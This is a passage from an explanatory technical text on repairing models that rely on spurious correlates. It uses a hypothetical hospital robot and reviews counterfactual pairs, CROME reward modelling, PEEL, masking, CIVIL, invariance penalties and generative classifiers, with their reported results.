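| 50% | 0.62 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 80% |

An agent that acts on the score may need many more copies. With the penalties used earlier, the robot enters when the predicted violation is below 0.25. Copying just over 3% of the cases is enough to stop the dangerous error of entering when the sign is down and the sensor is positive. But until the engineers have copied about 73% of the cases, the robot keeps making needless detours when the sign is up and the sensor is negative.

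Copying cases with both labels also avoids the drawback of adding only permitted cases, which left the robot trusting lowered signs.

### Changing the cause or the correlate

A pair can vary either the correlate (the sign) or the cause (the examination). If the engineers flip only the sign, the label stays the same. The label changes if they leave the sign alone and stage an examination in a room they first recorded without one. Varying the examination for all 1,000 doorways also produces 500 cases in each row of the first table, so either kind of pair breaks the link between signs and examinations.

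The two kinds of counterfactual pair require different knowledge. Flipping the sign requires someone to have identified it as a correlate. Staging an examination requires knowing only the cause, because features that stay the same across the pair, such as the sign, the lighting or the time of day, cannot explain why the label changed. This kind of pair can therefore weaken correlates that nobody has listed. It fails if other features change along with the cause. For example, staff who stage an examination may put up the sign out of habit, and the model then learns from the pair to use the sign again.

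### CROME: pairs written by a language model

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built a method called CROME around pairs that vary the cause. It trains reward models for language models, which often favour long or neatly formatted answers. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question with two answers and names five attributes that should determine quality. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
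2. It rewrites the worse answer to improve one attribute, or the better answer to damage one, with instructions to leave the rest alone. In the example, the version with damaged accuracy claims that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. Each rewrite forms a causal pair with its original, and the label marks the version with the better attribute as preferred.
3. The language model checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute enough and left the others intact.
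4. For neutral pairs, the researchers attach an unrelated question to two existing answers and label them as tied. Neither answer addresses the question, so differences in length or style should not matter.

With Δ for the difference between the two answers' scores, and σ(Δ) for the predicted probability that the first answer is better, the training loss is

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (μ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

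The first sum covers pairs with a preferred answer, which is labelled as the first, and the second covers ties. With μ set to 1, as in the experiments, each tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. The published formula has an extra minus sign in the second term, evidently a misprint, since it would reward large score differences between tied answers.

The researchers started from about 60,000 human-style comparisons in a public dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, produced roughly ten times as many causal pairs and an equal number of neutral ones. The researchers kept mainly the pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, which left them with about 3.5 times the original amount of data.

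The table gives the accuracy of three reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, each in the version that compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. RewardBench is a standard test, and reWordBench changes its wording or formatting while mostly preserving the meaning.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
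| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

CROME did slightly worse than both competitors on the held-out data, so an engineer who chose by held-out accuracy would have rejected the most robust model. However, RRM did better than CROME on difficult chat, with 69.2% against 65.8%, when the same base model scored each answer separately.

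When the reward models picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Harmful requests succeeded more often as the number of candidate answers grew, and CROME reduced this increase but did not prevent it. Going from 2 to 32 candidates raised the success rate from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

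Adding any of the tested kinds of neutral pair worked better than training on causal pairs alone. Pairs that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style, then labelled the rewrite and the better answer as tied. Simple paraphrases, another option, can accidentally change the meaning, and they vary style less than real answers do.

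The quality of the rewriting model matters too. When a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting, CROME's lead over the ordinary reward model on reWordBench fell by more than a third, from 12.7 to 7.9 points. Srivastava and colleagues nonetheless take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does not depend on a strong rewriting model.

A model trained on neutral pairs can also learn to ignore the spurious feature only in cases like those pairs. For the robot, an equivalent pair would be the same linen store with the sign up and with it down, both scored as permitted. A flexible model could learn that signs don't matter on linen stores and still follow them at treatment rooms. Likewise, a reward model could learn to ignore bullet points only in irrelevant answers. The improvement on reWordBench suggests that what the model learns carries over, at least in part, to relevant answers.

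### Edits that change more than intended

CROME's rewrites have the same kind of side effects that RATE corrects for. In the global warming example, the rewrite that damages clarity deletes the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also makes the answer shorter and less complete. The rewrite still passed the automatic check.

The researchers use neutral pairs to address this problem. If damaging an answer's clarity also shortens it, they present the same two answers again under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which discourages the model from rewarding length. Their theorem shows that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. It doesn't cover this case, though, because it assumes that changing a causal attribute never affects a spurious one.

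The list of attributes can also be wrong. The global warming example rightly counted format as a cause of quality, because the user had asked for a table, but the same researchers name formatting as a typical spurious correlate. Format matters much less for most questions, and a language model that listed it as a cause every time would strengthen the bias it was supposed to remove.

Human edits have also had mixed results. *SNLI* is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on difficult test cases. The benefit was associated with a greater variety of word sequences, which ordinary examples also provide. If an edit takes as long to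 write as a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits.

Later results, such as the 248 matched refusal examples that outperformed 22,000 generic ones, suggest that the benefit depends on targeting the cue the model relies on. Crowd workers who edit freely may never change that cue. The SNLI paper recommends expert guidance for this reason and describes edited examples as valuable for testing.

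### Correlates left out of the pairs

Repairing one correlate can make a model rely more visibly on another. Suppose that a trolley also stands outside the room during 90% of examinations and at 10% of other times, independently of the sign and the sensor. The model gives this cue a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. The table shows the model's log-odds for the right verdict at doorways where the sensor is right. A negative number means a wrong verdict, and "repaired" means that the training data contain a copy of every case with that cue flipped.

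| Doorway | No repair | Trolley repaired | Sign repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and trolley right | +6.53 | +4.33 | +3.58 | +1.39 |
| Only the sign wrong | +0.64 | −1.56 | +3.58 | +1.39 |
| Only the trolley wrong | +2.13 | +4.33 | −0.81 | +1.39 |
| Sign and trolley wrong | −3.76 | −1.56 | −0.81 | +1.39 |

Before any repair, the trolley and the sensor together outweigh a wrong sign. If a repair removes the model's reliance on the trolley, the sensor alone can't outweigh the sign, so the model starts to fail at doorways where only the sign is wrong. Removing its reliance on the sign instead causes the same problem at doorways where only the trolley is wrong.

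*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that this pattern holds generally for linear models in which each cue adds its own weight. Repairing another correlate never makes the worst group of cases worse, but it can make other groups worse. A complete repair isn't always necessary, because the cause only has to outweigh the remaining correlates combined. If the trolley cue were correct just 70% of the time, its weight would be 0.85, and repairing the sign alone would be enough.

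Photographs showed the same effect. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. The background matched the kind of bird in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%, the same reliabilities as the sign and the trolley. Repairing the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background repair, to 85.8% after the watermark repair, and to 98.2% after both.

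Repairs did not spread to cues that the pairs left out. In another experiment with eight artificial cues, repairing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

An automatic search can find some of the missing cues. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tries candidate edits, keeps those that change the model's score, retrains the model and repeats. It uses the score because when several cues support the same verdict, editing one may not change the verdict. With eight such cues, a search for edits that changed verdicts found nothing in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight.

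A more ambitious version uses language and vision models to propose the edits, based on the classifier's mistakes. With exact edits from a ready-made library, it reached 98.0% accuracy in the worst group of bird images. With edits made by an image generator, it reached only 78.9%, which was still better than no repair. Across the benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the check changed the background. On one benchmark of faces, where gender was the correlate of hair colour, the generated edits did not help.

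### Pairs with the wrong label

An edit can accidentally change the cause while the example keeps its old label. For example, an examination might end while somebody is changing the sign for the edited copy. According to Alavi, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) documented such errors in language data.

If a share δ of the edited cases has this fault, the sensor seems less reliable than it is. It appears to be right in p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ of cases, where p is its true reliability. For the hospital's sensor, this is 0.8 − 0.6δ. If no correlates remain, the model still gives the right verdicts as long as this number is above 0.5, so up to half of the copies could be faulty. If a trolley that is right 70% of the time remains, the sensor must appear more than 70% reliable, and the limit on faulty copies drops to 17%. In general,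 the limit is

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where R is the sum of the weights of the correlates that remain.

Rare violations lower the limit further. If every correlate is repaired and the sensor is nearly perfect, the limit is roughly the share of the rarer label. If only 2% of doorways had examinations, a faulty-edit rate of 2% could make the model permit everything. In the bird images, where the rarer class made up 21% of the data, Alavi first predicted a limit of 10% for a repair of the background alone, then lowered it to 3% to allow for the imbalance. In the experiment, a faulty-edit rate of 5% cut accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

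Checking a sample of the edits by hand takes relatively little effort and protects against faulty ones. To test this, Alavi included a type of edit that replaced the bird with one from the other class but kept the original label. All 50 sampled edits of this type were faulty, so the audit removed the type. Without the audit, accuracy in the worst group fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

### Losing useful information

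The repaired robot makes four times as many errors in the old wards as before, because it ignores a sign that is right 95% of the time there. The size of this increase depends on how well the model can recognise the cause. In Alavi's experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, a small network trained from scratch could classify only about 73% of images correctly from the animals themselves. The four artificial cues raised its accuracy on ordinary test images to 99.2%, but it got every image in the worst group wrong. Repairing all four cues raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.9%, and the network could not do much better without learning to recognise the animals better.

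A better examination sensor would therefore help the hospital more than more copies would. If the hospital knows where the signs are reliable, it could also use the original model in the old wards and the repaired one in the new wing. This keeps the 95% accuracy in the old wards, but somebody has to notice when staff there change how they use the signs.

### Other ways to repair the model

The alternatives to augmentation require different information. The table compares them on the hospital example, assuming that each method works as intended.

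| Method | Information needed | Main cost | Accuracy in old wards | Accuracy in new wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with the sign flipped | The sign is a correlate | Making and checking copies | 80% | 80% |
| Removing the sign from the inputs | The sign is a correlate and can be separated from the cause | Losing the sign's information everywhere | 80% | 80% |
| People marking what matters | The cause | Teachers' time and equipment | 80% | 80% |
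| Penalty for unstable features | Which data come from wards where signs differ in reliability | Collecting varied data and tuning the penalty | 80% | 80% |
| Generative classifier | Nothing about the cause or the correlate | More computation for each verdict | 95% | 50% |

### Masking

Engineers can delete the sign if it is a separate input, but with camera images they have to hide or discount part of the picture. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to mark the regions that matter for a task, such as the robot's gripper and the object it has to move. Annotators marked the relevant objects in the first frame of each training video, and software carried the marks through the remaining frames.

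While a robot policy learns from demonstrations, an extra loss penalises differences between its attention and the mask. The trained policy runs on ordinary camera images without the mask. The two objectives often conflict, so the researchers remove any part of the attention update that opposes the update for learning the right actions. They did this in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without this step.

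The researchers trained the policy π0.5 on five real-robot tasks, including assembling a lamp and folding cloth. They ran each task 30 times in the familiar setting and 30 times with added distractions, such as unused furniture parts or an open cabinet door. Masking raised the average success rate from 60% to 69% in the familiar setting and from 27% to 53% with the distractions.

These tests show that the policy resists new distractions, but they don't show that it has stopped relying on a spurious correlate. The unused furniture parts had not accompanied a particular action in training, so the researchers did not vary a learned cue independently of the real cause. The policy's attention also matched the masks much more closely, but training had optimised that match directly, so the success rates are better evidence.

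Masking also works only on regions of an image, so it cannot separate an object's colour from its shape. It helps with norms only if the cause is visible in the image. Sun and colleagues expect failures when relevance is ambiguous, when something blocks the view of the object, or when a scene differs too much from the annotated ones.

### Asking people what matters

The robot learning method *CIVIL* collects similar information during the demonstrations. A teacher attaches small printed markers to some relevant objects and mentions others aloud, for example by telling the robot to look at the light on the coffee machine. Software finds these objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The robot first learns the task from the masked images, with the markers' recorded positions as additional guidance. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the unmasked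 images, so the robot needs neither markers nor instructions when it works alone.

The researchers planted correlates in the training scenes. For instance, a button the robot had to press always stood in front of a yellow cup, and a tomato can was present whenever the robot had to stir vegetables instead of scooping meat. In tests that broke these links, *CIVIL* had a significantly higher success rate than two competing methods on all four tasks.

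Ten volunteers also taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave an average of about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine when they added explanations using markers and speech. The researchers trained each method on about seven minutes of pooled data. The robot trained with explanations succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for the one trained only on demonstrations. The study was small, and eight of the ten volunteers had interacted with robots before.

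The second network could reintroduce a spurious correlate. If the yellow cup is behind the button in every complete image, the network could use the cup's position to locate the button. The method can avoid this by adding images of other arrangements, which need markers and descriptions but no demonstrations. Some of the method's advantage may come from these extra images.

A nurse could similarly mark the examination couch or tell the robot to check whether a patient is behind the curtain. This is easier than listing every possible correlate, but the nurse must know what makes entry wrong and be able to point to it or describe it.

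### Penalties for unstable features

Sometimes nobody can name the cause or the correlate, but the data come from several places. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between those places to find stable features. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, use the following version, where Φ is the model's score, L_e is its loss in environment e, and κ is the strength of the penalty:

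min_Φ Σ_e [L_e(Φ) + κ · (dL_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The multiplier w rescales all the scores. If a larger or smaller multiplier would reduce the loss in some environment, the scores are too weak or too strong there, and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only if the scores have the right strength in every environment.

Suppose the signs are right at 95% of doorways in one ward and 70% in another, while the sensor is right at 80% in both. The sign's proper weight is 2.94 in the first ward and 0.85 in the second, so no single weight suits both, while the sensor's is 1.39 in both. In a model that adds a weight for each input, the only two solutions with no penalty are using the sensor alone with a weight of 1.39 and always giving a score of zero. The first has the lower loss, so a strong enough penalty selects the sensor.

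The method works only if the reliability of the signs differs between the wards and that of the sensor does not. If signs were right at 95% of doorways in both wards, a model that relied on them would receive no penalty. If the sensor worked better in one ward than in the other, the weight it should get would vary too, and the penalty would discourage the model from using the cause. Alavi cites a general result by Lin and colleagues that explains why some outside information is necessary. Two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable.

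Ovinnikov and Buhmann applied the penalty to the classifier that supplies the learner's reward in adversarial imitation. In a simple navigation task, they compared the penalised and ordinary versions across two algorithms, four training schedules and four penalty strengths. The penalised version did better in only 16 of 32 comparisons, which does not support their description of the benefit as consistent. Results were better on simulated walking robots. For the simulated ant, the average reward rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, though it varied widely between runs. For both experiments, they reported no test in which a planted correlate stopped holding.

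### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what typical examples of each class look like, then chooses the class that makes a new example most likely. It calculates the probability of a label y for an input x from

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x) directly, which makes it vulnerable to gradient starvation. A generative classifier has to model the entire input, so the other features still provide a training signal after it has learned an easy one.

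*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks, with all models trained from scratch. The table gives overall accuracy on data like the training data, then accuracy on the worst-performing group or on data from a new source.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, hard cases | Generative, hard cases |
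|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all the hard cases without any information about the correlates. Classifying toxic comments is the task closest to a norm model's, and there they scored 8 points higher on hard cases but almost 11 points lower on familiar data. The gap on bird images would probably be smaller in practice, since few engineers would train an image classifier from scratch. An ordinary classifier that Alavi first trained on a large collection of photographs reached 74.1% in the worst group of the bird benchmark.

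The drawback is the extra computation. A text classifier has to process each input once for every possible label, or twice for a norm model. An image classifier has to process it many times per label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak say takes too much computation to be practical at present.

A generative classifier would not help the hospital robot. It would learn how often signs and positive readings occur with and without examinations, then multiply the likelihood ratios. This gives the same weights as before, 2.94 and 1.39, because the sign is the better predictor in the training wards. Generative training can correct a preference for features that are easy to learn, but not a preference that the training data justify. The researchers found a similar limit in a simulation with one reliable and one spurious feature. When they quadrupled the random variation in the reliable feature, the generative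 classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar data and hard cases.
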